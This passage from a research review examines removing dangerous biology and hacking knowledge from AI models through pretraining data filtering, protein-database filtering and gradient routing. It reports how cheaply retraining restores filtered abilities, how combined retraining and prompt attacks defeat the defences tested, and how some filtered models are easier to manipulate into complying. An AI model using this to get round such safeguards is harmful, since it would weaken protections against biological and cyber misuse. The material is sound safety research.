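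O'Brien and colleagues made the keyword list by giving Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and asking it for scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. They then used the same model to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, leaving 6,178. Their published sample includes "filoviruses" (the family that contains Ebola), but also "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "microcephaly". Documents with two or more listed terms go on to the second stage, and the rest stay in the training data.

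The second stage is a small text classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which estimates the probability that a document contains proxy knowledge. Its training examples included the forget papers and general biology papers. Web pages rarely look like scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news-style articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. They set a very low threshold, so the filter drops a document if the classifier gives any part of it more than a 1.05% chance of containing proxy knowledge. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the language model.

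The "strong" filter skips the classifier and drops everything the keyword list flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the first training stage and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" filter does the same in the first stage but uses the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Both err on the side of removing too much. Using the classifier in both stages with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94% in the first and 2.02% in the final one.

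### What the filtered models knew

The table shows scores on the original WMDP biology questions, the two repaired versions and MMLU, in per cent:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 questions, guessable ones removed | 1,076 questions, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

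The filtered models do about as well as random guessing when the answer options are hidden. On the 868 questions, they keep roughly half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that remaining margin probably comes from test-taking skill, since removing the guessable questions did not remove every shortcut.

Filtering might also lower scores by removing practice questions, leaving the model less used to the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model's lower score reflects missing knowledge.

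General abilities changed little. Across MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading, the average score was 56.1% with no filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. The weak filter's apparent benefit comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The effect of filtering on harmless knowledge close to the target is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues checked school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with WMDP. RMU did the most collateral damage in virology, so virology would have been the most useful comparison between filtering and RMU.

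### Documents the filter gets wrong

A filter can make two kinds of mistake, and two measures describe them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents removed}}{\text{all dangerous documents}}$$

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, which is applied before the classifier, has only 44% precision at 98% recall. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly attributes these figures to the "hazardous biology classifier".

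Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are dangerous. With 98% recall, the list catches 9,800 of them and leaves 200 in the training data. With 44% precision, those 9,800 are 44% of the roughly 22,300 documents it removes, so it also removes about 12,500 harmless ones.

The real losses are probably much larger, because precision depends on how common dangerous documents are. O'Brien and colleagues measured the 44% on a test set in which 36% of documents were proxy material, a far higher share than on the web. The test set also contained thousands of harmless web documents chosen because the list had flagged them, and each counted as an error.

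Llama labelled about 8,500 of the roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as proxy material, a precision of 11%. The list flags 84,200 documents per million in the first training stage. If the labelled documents are representative, about 9,600 of those are proxy material and 74,600 are harmless. The example therefore gets the number of dangerous documents about right but understates the number of harmless documents lost by a factor of six.

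Nobody can correct recall in the same way, because Llama only labelled web documents that the list had already flagged. The 98% figure applies mostly to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. A web page that explains the same material in everyday words might contain only one listed term, or none, so the filter would miss it.

Removing so many harmless documents barely hurt general test scores, since web text is plentiful and the researchers replaced what they removed. The model would do worse on specialised subjects whose vocabulary is on the list, but broad exams hardly test those subjects.

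Filtering can lose less if it removes only parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as the target because they couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their classifier marks individual tokens. During training, the model either doesn't learn to predict the marked tokens or receives a placeholder instead. For the same loss of medical ability, this damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

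The effect also grew with model size. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the filtered model's computation when the filter had removed documents, and less than one seven-thousandth when it had removed tokens. They also found that, given enough training, a poor classifier can still work well if developers lower its threshold and accept losing more harmless text.

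Choosing text by topic is an approximation, because a passage can be about a dangerous subject and teach the model nothing. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, measures the text's influence directly. It trained one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models mostly on the WMDP forget papers and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on biosecurity material. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This method picks out useful text far more precisely than topic does, but it requires a measure of the capability, and the filter will miss text that teaches anything the measure doesn't cover.

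### Retraining a filtered model

If a model never learned something, unrelated training should have nothing to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on Wikipedia text, and the models' biothreat scores did not change. The same training quickly removed the protection from an unfiltered model they had treated with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for forget text away from their original direction.

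They then trained the models directly on the forget papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, going through the papers twice. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, says that this improved the filtered models' scores but left them well below the unfiltered model's. The paper reports that filtering's advantage over the methods applied after training was more than a factor of ten.

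This is strong evidence that filtering prevents learning instead of hiding what the model learned. But filtering is a more modest obstacle to a determined attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of filtering viral proteins, estimates that one such retraining run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more training steps would cost very little, but they expect good training data to be the bottleneck, citing the high cost of making WMDP. That probably overstates the difficulty for an attacker, who doesn't need exam questions and could collect published papers by searching PubMed. Unpublished details would be much harder to get.

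Other experiments give very different figures. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia without biology articles. Restoring its performance took 85 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers for a filtered one-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one.

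The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts the text of medical papers. A model can quickly improve at that by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary, but to answer a question about a particular mutation it has to know the relevant fact. A claim that a filter withstands some number of tokens therefore means little unless it states which test was used.

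Glarou and Jaggi also show that developers can use the removed documents to strengthen the protection. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. It then took 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. General performance barely changed, though the model got somewhat worse at biology questions.

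### One source for the filter, the attack and the test

Nearly everything in *Deep Ignorance* descends from the same collection of biology papers:

| Part of the study | Where the material came from |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | Papers in WMDP's forget set |
| Classifier | The same papers, rewritten versions of them, general biology papers and labelled web documents |
| Retraining attack | The forget set itself |
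| Main test | WMDP's biology questions, whose source papers are in the forget set |
| Test with the source supplied | 1,000 new questions based on abstracts from the forget set |

This makes the result of the retraining attack more impressive, because the filtered models still do worse than the unfiltered one after the attacker trains them on the papers the exam was based on.

The keyword list was made from the papers behind WMDP's questions, so it is very likely to catch those papers, which makes it easier for the filter to succeed. The low scores still show that the models didn't pick up the same facts from the 90% of documents that remained. But any topic that WMDP's writers overlooked, or left out as too sensitive, may be missing from both the keyword list and the test. The study also doesn't show how quickly a filtered model would learn from other material, such as laboratory protocols.

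One failed experiment suggests that the test partly measures familiarity with the subject's language. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget papers with false information, expecting that training on them would make a second model even less capable. Instead, the second model's biothreat scores often rose. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the model exploit shortcuts in the questions.

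Rathi and Radford's work on medicine provides a more independent check. They tested their filtered models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, which were not written from the filter's training data. The models scored at about chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering can therefore remove enough knowledge to lower scores on a test from another source, at least when the target is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary. Biothreat knowledge is a narrow part of biology and is much harder to separate from the rest.

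### Dangerous text placed in the prompt

Filtered models can still use what they read, so they did well on the 1,000 questions when the prompt included the source abstract. One would expect this from a model that has lost some facts but kept its ability to read scientific text.

Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths to filtering. It failed quickly under further training, but it stopped models from answering correctly even when the prompt contained the abstract. Adding it to a filtered model protected against each attack separately, but none of the defences tested withstood a combined attack, in which the researchers retrained the model and then gave it the abstract.

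A model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt can be an advantage for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted scientists a version connected to a database of the filtered-out material, while everyone else gets the model without it. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot control what users put in the prompt.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

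Filtering has worked less well at reducing toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Two papers, including *Safety Pretraining* (2025), filtered harmful text out of training data and then trained the models to behave safely. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. Both papers suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

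O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies only to tendencies. A model can learn to be rude, or to try to help with a crime, from many kinds of text, and neither requires specific knowledge. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents should keep the model from learning it.

They tested the first half of this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, but considerably easier to manipulate with examples of compliance in the prompt.

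Rathi and Radford's experiments support the second half. Their token-filtered models, trained with medical text removed, learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. If models needed dangerous knowledge to recognise requests for it, removing the medical text should have made this refusal harder to teach.

Rathi and Radford cite many earlier studies in which filtering reduced toxic output, which is evidence that it does affect tendencies. This is compatible with the findings in *Safety Pretraining*, because a model may produce less toxic text in ordinary use and still be easier to provoke deliberately. The hypothesis that filtering doesn't work for tendencies is therefore too strong, and should cover only resistance to deliberate attack.

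The comparison behind this hypothesis is also uneven, because the biology experiments tested whether a model could give the right answer, whereas the others mainly tested whether it would try to comply. The models also differed in size, training data and filters. A fairer test would filter the same training data twice, once to remove a body of facts and once to remove a tendency, then attack both models in the same ways. The hypothesis is plausible, but so far the evidence for it comes from only a few small models.

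### What developers have done

By 2025, several large developers had said they filtered training data for safety. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them had described the method, the amount removed and the effect on the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that developers' published documents about their models still often omit how much data they filtered.

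In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared several classifiers but had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had Claude write some. They used its answers to WMDP questions as harmful documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless ones.

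A large model given written instructions about what to flag did best on this test, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model cost too much to run on every document, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck the documents the small one had flagged. The language model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions, although the filtering was meant to lower its score. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real training documents differ too much from the invented ones. The classifiers' ranking on the proxy dataset did not hold for the actual task.

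The small classifier alone did better, lowering the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8% with no significant loss on other tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of them. A model that scores so close to chance has little knowledge to remove, so the result is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* of how filtering would affect a capable model. Chen and colleagues left testing the model's resistance to retraining for later work. O'Brien welcomed the agreement between the two studies but found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

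More recently, in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Kimi, the company's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the model was not trained from scratch on filtered data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed hacking ability rising as this further training grew. The company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

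Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts by giving the model a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. The model had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for the earlier model, Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

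There are two likely reasons why so much of the ability remained. Kimi K3 may have learned a great deal about security before Moonshot removed anything. Finding a flaw in a program also takes the same understanding of code as writing or repairing a program, so ordinary programming practice would improve both. If the second reason matters most, filtering from the start wouldn't help much either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this kind of hacking, which is neither a set of facts nor a tendency, among the capabilities for which the value of filtering is still an open question.

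## Filtering viral proteins out of protein models

A filter for dangerous text has to classify each document by its subject, and the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged far more harmless web pages than dangerous ones. Protein databases are much better labelled and usually record which organism a protein comes from, so a developer can use those records to find and remove most viral proteins. If such a filter still falls short, mislabelled data is unlikely to be the main reason.

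### What a protein model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. In the most common design, the model learns to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. Mutations that break an important protein tend to die out, so the surviving strings carry information about what works. To predict the hidden letters well, the model must learn which positions can vary and which change together, often because they touch when the protein folds.

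Such a model can then score a mutation that was not in its training data. If it gives the new letter a very low probability at that position, the mutation probably harms the protein. Bjerregaard, Groth and colleagues describe these models in *Foundation models of protein sequences* as central to protein science, including the design of new proteins.

The same abilities could help someone alter a virus. Developers usually publish the weights of biological models, so they can't refuse requests or see what users do. Leaving viruses out of the training data is one of the few precautions that remain in place after release.

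### What developers have left out

Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, works on DNA instead of proteins. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease, and their tests suggested that the exclusion worked. Evo 2's scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and the proteins it generated for those viruses were essentially random. They also warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

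The company EvolutionaryScale chose different data to filter for its protein model, ESM3-open. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from organisms on the US list of select agents and toxins, which are pathogens and poisons under special legal controls. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that deals with protein functions.

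The company compared ESM3-open with a similar model trained without these precautions. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for others. Predictions of how viral proteins fold worsened only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This small decline is plausible because folding follows the same physics in every organism, while the mutations a protein tolerates depend more on its family.

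Neither developer's tests showed how the effect changes with model size, or how much further training it would take to undo.

### The same model with and without viruses

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a study of both questions in October 2026. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design from scratch, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some saw the full database of about 50 million proteins. Others saw it after one of four filters:

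| What the filter removes | Share of the database |
|---|---|
| Virus families with members that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Virus families with members that infect any eukaryote | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus non-viral proteins that resemble theirs | 4.8% |

They tested three abilities: predicting hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The score for the first is the average loss,

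$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid \text{rest of the protein})$$

where $x_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$ and $L$ is the number of positions. If filtering raises the loss by $\Delta$, the probability that the model gives to the right amino acid is typically multiplied by $e^{-\Delta}$.

These are the changes on viral proteins when the filter removed all viruses:

| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in correlation with measured mutation effects | Change in precision on contacts (percentage points) |
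|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 |

The largest filtered model typically gave the right amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model of the same size ($e^{-0.173} \approx 0.84$), while the difference at the smallest size was under 1%. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 at any size.

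The effect grows with model size because small models learn little about viruses even without a filter. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23. So filtering mostly prevents an improvement that larger models would otherwise make, as Rathi and Radford also found with medical text.

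The three tests agree, which is reassuring because the mutation test compares the model's predictions with laboratory measurements and so doesn't just repeat its training task. However, the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and training was shorter than for the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, which suggests that full training would produce a larger gap than the table shows.

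### Where the loss fell

The breakdown by virus group is less encouraging than the study's summary, which describes the effect as concentrated among proteins from human-infecting viruses, the desired result for a safety filter. These results are for the 650-million-parameter model, again with all viruses removed. Each group leaves out the viruses in the groups below it.

| Group of viruses | Increase in loss | Share of the total increase |
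|---|---|---|
| Bacteriophages and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other families that infect eukaryotes | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other families that infect humans | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

"Pathogens of concern" are human-infecting viruses on official biosecurity lists. They and influenza A account for less than 6% of the total increase in loss. Most of the effect is on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses made up 18% of the viral test proteins but about 78% of the largest model's increase in loss, not counting families with very few test proteins. In the mutation results, six of the 31 viral datasets involve retroviruses, and these six account for over half of the average drop. No other family showed a drop that the researchers could be confident about.

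The likely reason is that the unfiltered models did best on retroviruses, so their performance there had the furthest to fall. Across virus families, filtering tended to reduce performance more where the unfiltered model had done better. A small drop for a dangerous virus may therefore mean that the unfiltered model never learned much about it, or that the filtered model learned nearly as much from other proteins. The size of the drop doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and averaging over all viruses hides the problem.

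### Good labels and what they leave unsolved

The researchers took the viruses' hosts from a database. It listed no human host for three hantaviruses that cause disease in people, so they added those by hand. Nine entries on the biosecurity lists couldn't be matched to the catalogue of species automatically, and one automatic match was wrong. The host labels are also coarse, because a whole family counts as human-infecting if any member infects humans, so the group includes many viruses that don't.

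These problems are small compared with those of the text filters, and someone who knows the subject can find and fix them. A harder problem is that some non-viral proteins resemble viral ones. The widest filter removes these lookalikes too, and they make up about 82% of what it removes. Removing them made no detectable difference to the smallest models, but it raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, half as much again as removing the viral proteins alone. Larger models evidently learn something about viral proteins from non-viral ones, so a filter that removes only viral proteins becomes less effective as models grow.

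Removing the lookalikes hardly affected the loss on other proteins. This suggests that developers can filter widely without much harm, although the average could hide worse performance on the non-viral families that had the most data removed.

The leak between virus families was much smaller. When the researchers removed only some families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, it got worse mainly at those families. This helps anyone who wants to restrict data on a few dangerous viruses without hindering other research, but it also means the filter gives almost no protection against a family left off the list. Protection is also weaker when a model learns about close relatives of an excluded virus. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and found that learning about some viruses carried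 over much more readily to closely related ones than to distant ones. They also found that the model had some relevant information despite the exclusion, though they say this does not show a real-world threat.

### Restoring the ability for about $80

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the proteins that the filter had removed. Average performance on viral proteins returned to the level of the unfiltered models. The extra training cost between $47 and $79 in computing time in the most expensive case, which was predicting amino acids with the 3-billion-parameter model.

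The labels were about as good as labels get, so labelling errors can't explain this result. The filtered model had already learned how proteins work in general from tens of millions of other proteins, and had to learn only what is specific to viral ones. A perfect filter would leave it in the same position. Filtered language models were more resistant in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but the dollar cost was low there too.

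The cost of recovery rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That seems optimistic, because if the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 30 times larger than their largest would still cost only about $2,400. This extrapolation is crude, but the computing cost would have to be many times higher to deter a well-funded group.

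The estimate doesn't include finding and preparing the data, and it assumes that someone knows how to do the training. The researchers consider the first omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. The necessary skills aren't unusual either, since virologists further train protein models on viral proteins for ordinary research, as in *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* (Sawhney et al., 2025). Even without a filter, protein models are trained on relatively few viral proteins, so legitimate users have good reasons to do the same kind of training that undoes the safeguard.

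Training the filtered model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins also closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. This resembles the benign relearning that brings back unlearned knowledge, but this model had never been trained on viruses, so it had no such knowledge to recover. It had probably become better at predicting the effects of mutations in general. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and still scored clearly higher.

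The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. The retraining result matters much less for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where outsiders can't change the weights.

### Whether "viral" means dangerous

Even an accurate "viral" label is a poor proxy for danger to humans, because most viral proteins in the database have nothing to do with human disease. About 70% of those that the all-virus filter removed come from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses. Bacteriophages are also useful. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes researchers who used AI models, including Evo 2, to design bacteriophages that attack the bacterium *E. coli*, and notes that such viruses might treat infections that are becoming harder to treat. Evo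 2's narrower exclusion allows that work, whereas a filter on all viruses would remove the relevant data.

The category is too narrow in other respects. Ricin comes from a plant and botulinum toxin from bacteria, so a filter on viruses misses both, except where a protein happens to resemble a viral one. EvolutionaryScale covered part of this gap by using the select-agent list, which is based more on danger than on taxonomy. But someone has to draw up such a list and keep it current, which requires some of the same judgement that made text hard to label.

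Even a perfect list of dangerous proteins wouldn't settle what the tests measure. A model that predicts which mutations a viral protein tolerates could help someone design a vaccine that keeps working as the virus changes, but it could also help someone who wants to cause harm. In either case, the model predicts one property of one protein. A whole virus's behaviour depends on many proteins working together, and making a virus takes laboratory work that the model doesn't do.

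The researchers call their measurements proxies and acknowledge that no benchmark yet exists for translating a change in a protein model's scores into a change in biological risk. Their results are good evidence that filtering removes a capability selectively and that retraining restores it with little compute. It is unknown whether a drop of 0.124 in a correlation would hinder anyone trying to cause harm. Most of that drop comes from retroviruses, so it is weak evidence about the effect on viruses on the biosecurity lists.

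## Confining biology knowledge to chosen parameters

A language model can learn from every dangerous document that a filter misses. Instead of filtering, developers can leave the documents in the training data, control which parameters learn from them, and delete those parameters afterwards. To delete the knowledge, they need to know which parameters hold it. They can search for those parameters in a finished model or choose them before training starts.

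### Searching a finished model

Causal tracing is an influential method of searching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt saying that the Space Needle is in the city of, which the model has to complete. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but at one place in the model they put back the activations from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the fact:

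$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Here $o$ is the right answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the noisy subject, $r$ is the rest of the prompt, and $v_{t,\ell}$ denotes the clean activations for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information is.

Hase and colleagues found that the map was a poor guide to where to change a fact. They tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by applying ROME at different layers. ROME is an editing method that replaces a fact with a false one by changing a single layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised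 this to only 94.8%.

Tracing had little left to predict with ROME, which worked well at every layer except the last. But the result was similar with editing methods that succeeded less evenly, and when Hase and colleagues erased facts instead of replacing them, which is closer to unlearning. In all these tests, tracing explained at most 3.2 further percentage points of the variation in editing success. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what another contributes. Tracing may therefore locate information correctly without helping to choose which parameters to change.

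### The prompts used to search

Where a search locates knowledge also depends on the questions researchers ask. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for "knowledge neurons", the few units that matter most when a model recalls a fact. For each fact, they repeated the search with several wordings of the same question and calculated the share of neurons found with more than one wording.

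In Llama 3 8B, three search methods all classified the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. For these facts, only about 3% of the neurons were found more than once. The cut-off between consistent and inconsistent facts is somewhat arbitrary, but even for consistent facts the average was only 16–19%.

Noise in the search methods could explain part of this, so the erasure experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording to zero. For inconsistent facts, this scored 0.34 out of 1 for erasing the answer to that wording but only 0.04 for the other wordings, so the neurons mattered mainly for the wording used to find them. Erasing all the neurons found for any of the wordings raised the score for the other wordings to 0.40. But it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, and lowered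 the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50.

A set of search prompts can be too narrow in the same way as a forget set. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the layers where a model looks up a fact instead of the later layers that turn it into an answer. The reasoning is that if the fact is still in the activations, someone may find another way to get it out.

### Does unlearning in the right place work better?

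*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares three search methods with picking parameters at random. The researchers used TOFU's invented authors and allowed unlearning to change only 10% of the vectors in which the model is thought to store facts. Their score summarizes how much a model forgets and retains over the course of unlearning. On Llama 3.1 8B, random selection scored 0.529 and the best search method 0.525. On OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 0.582 and 0.542.

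To rule out the possibility that the search methods had found the wrong place, Lee and colleagues trained a model on the retain set and then taught it the forget set by changing only a randomly chosen 10% of the vectors, so they knew where the new facts were. Unlearning in those vectors was no better than unlearning in a different 10%, with any of four methods. For example, NPO on Llama scored 0.619 when applied to the vectors that held the new facts and 0.625 when applied to the other set.

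In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for localization. They planted the personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The people were split into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own 5% of the eligible parameters, while ordinary text trained the whole model. They then checked whether unlearning changed the parameters that held the details. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen parameter from those assigned to the details changed more than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 means the method was no better than chance. In the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of three existing methods was SimNPO, a variant of NPO, which scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses very well.

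Boglioni and colleagues also built an "oracle", an unlearning method that was given the right parameters and changed only those. They retrained all the unlearned models on other people's details, then asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The fewest addresses were recovered from the oracle's model, but SimNPO prevented recovery of phone and driver's licence numbers just as well.

The two studies may disagree because Lee and colleagues scored the models straight after unlearning, when a change in the wrong place can hide a fact as effectively as a change in the right one. Retraining is more likely to expose the difference. The evidence for localization is still modest. The oracle also used a different unlearning objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain its whole advantage, and in both studies the researchers put the facts in a known place themselves. *Storage Is Not Strategy*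 (2026) treats evidence about location as only one input when choosing which parameters to update.

Nobody has such a record for an ordinary model, and its knowledge may not be in one place. Boglioni and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who train on sensitive data consider confining what the model memorizes to chosen parameters from the start.

### Choosing the place during training

Gradient routing confines biology knowledge to chosen parameters. During ordinary training, each example produces a gradient that changes parameters throughout the model. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues block or reduce parts of that gradient depending on the example's label. The model still uses all its parameters to make the prediction, but the example changes only the chosen ones.

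To remove a capability, the expand, route and ablate method adds new neurons to some layers, trains the model from scratch while routing the forget examples to those neurons, and then deletes the neurons. A short round of training on retain data repairs the damage from the deletion.

Confining knowledge to chosen parameters has an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete, because the chosen region also picks up related material that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. With perfect labels, filtering would be enough. In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and routed only the word "California" to a single number among the activations of several layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

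One experiment tested whether absorption helps with removal by training a small model on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, gradient routing removed the capability better than filtering did.

### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the forget material. In each layer of their larger model, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. They call the parameters in the reserved part the forget parameters and the rest the retain parameters.

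Training data comes in three groups. The forget and retain groups contain examples whose labels are fairly certain, and everything else is unlabelled:

| Example | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | All | Forget parameters only |
| Labelled retain | Retain parameters only | Retain parameters only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For a labelled forget example $x$, the simplest form of the update is

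$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\ell(x;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For labelled retain examples, the method sets the forget parameters to zero while the model makes its prediction, which accustoms the model to working without them. When training ends, developers set the forget parameters to zero permanently.

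Cloud and colleagues' version blocks the gradient at the activations. This disrupts the training of earlier parts of the model by changing the signal that reaches them, and it lets forget examples alter some parameters that stay in the model. SGTM avoids both problems by calculating the full gradient before discarding the part for the retain parameters.

### Removing Spanish when some of it has no label

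The first experiment used simple children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, 1.2 billion tokens in total. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They knew which stories were Spanish, so they could hide some of the labels. A filter would leave those stories in the training data, while SGTM treats them as unlabelled.

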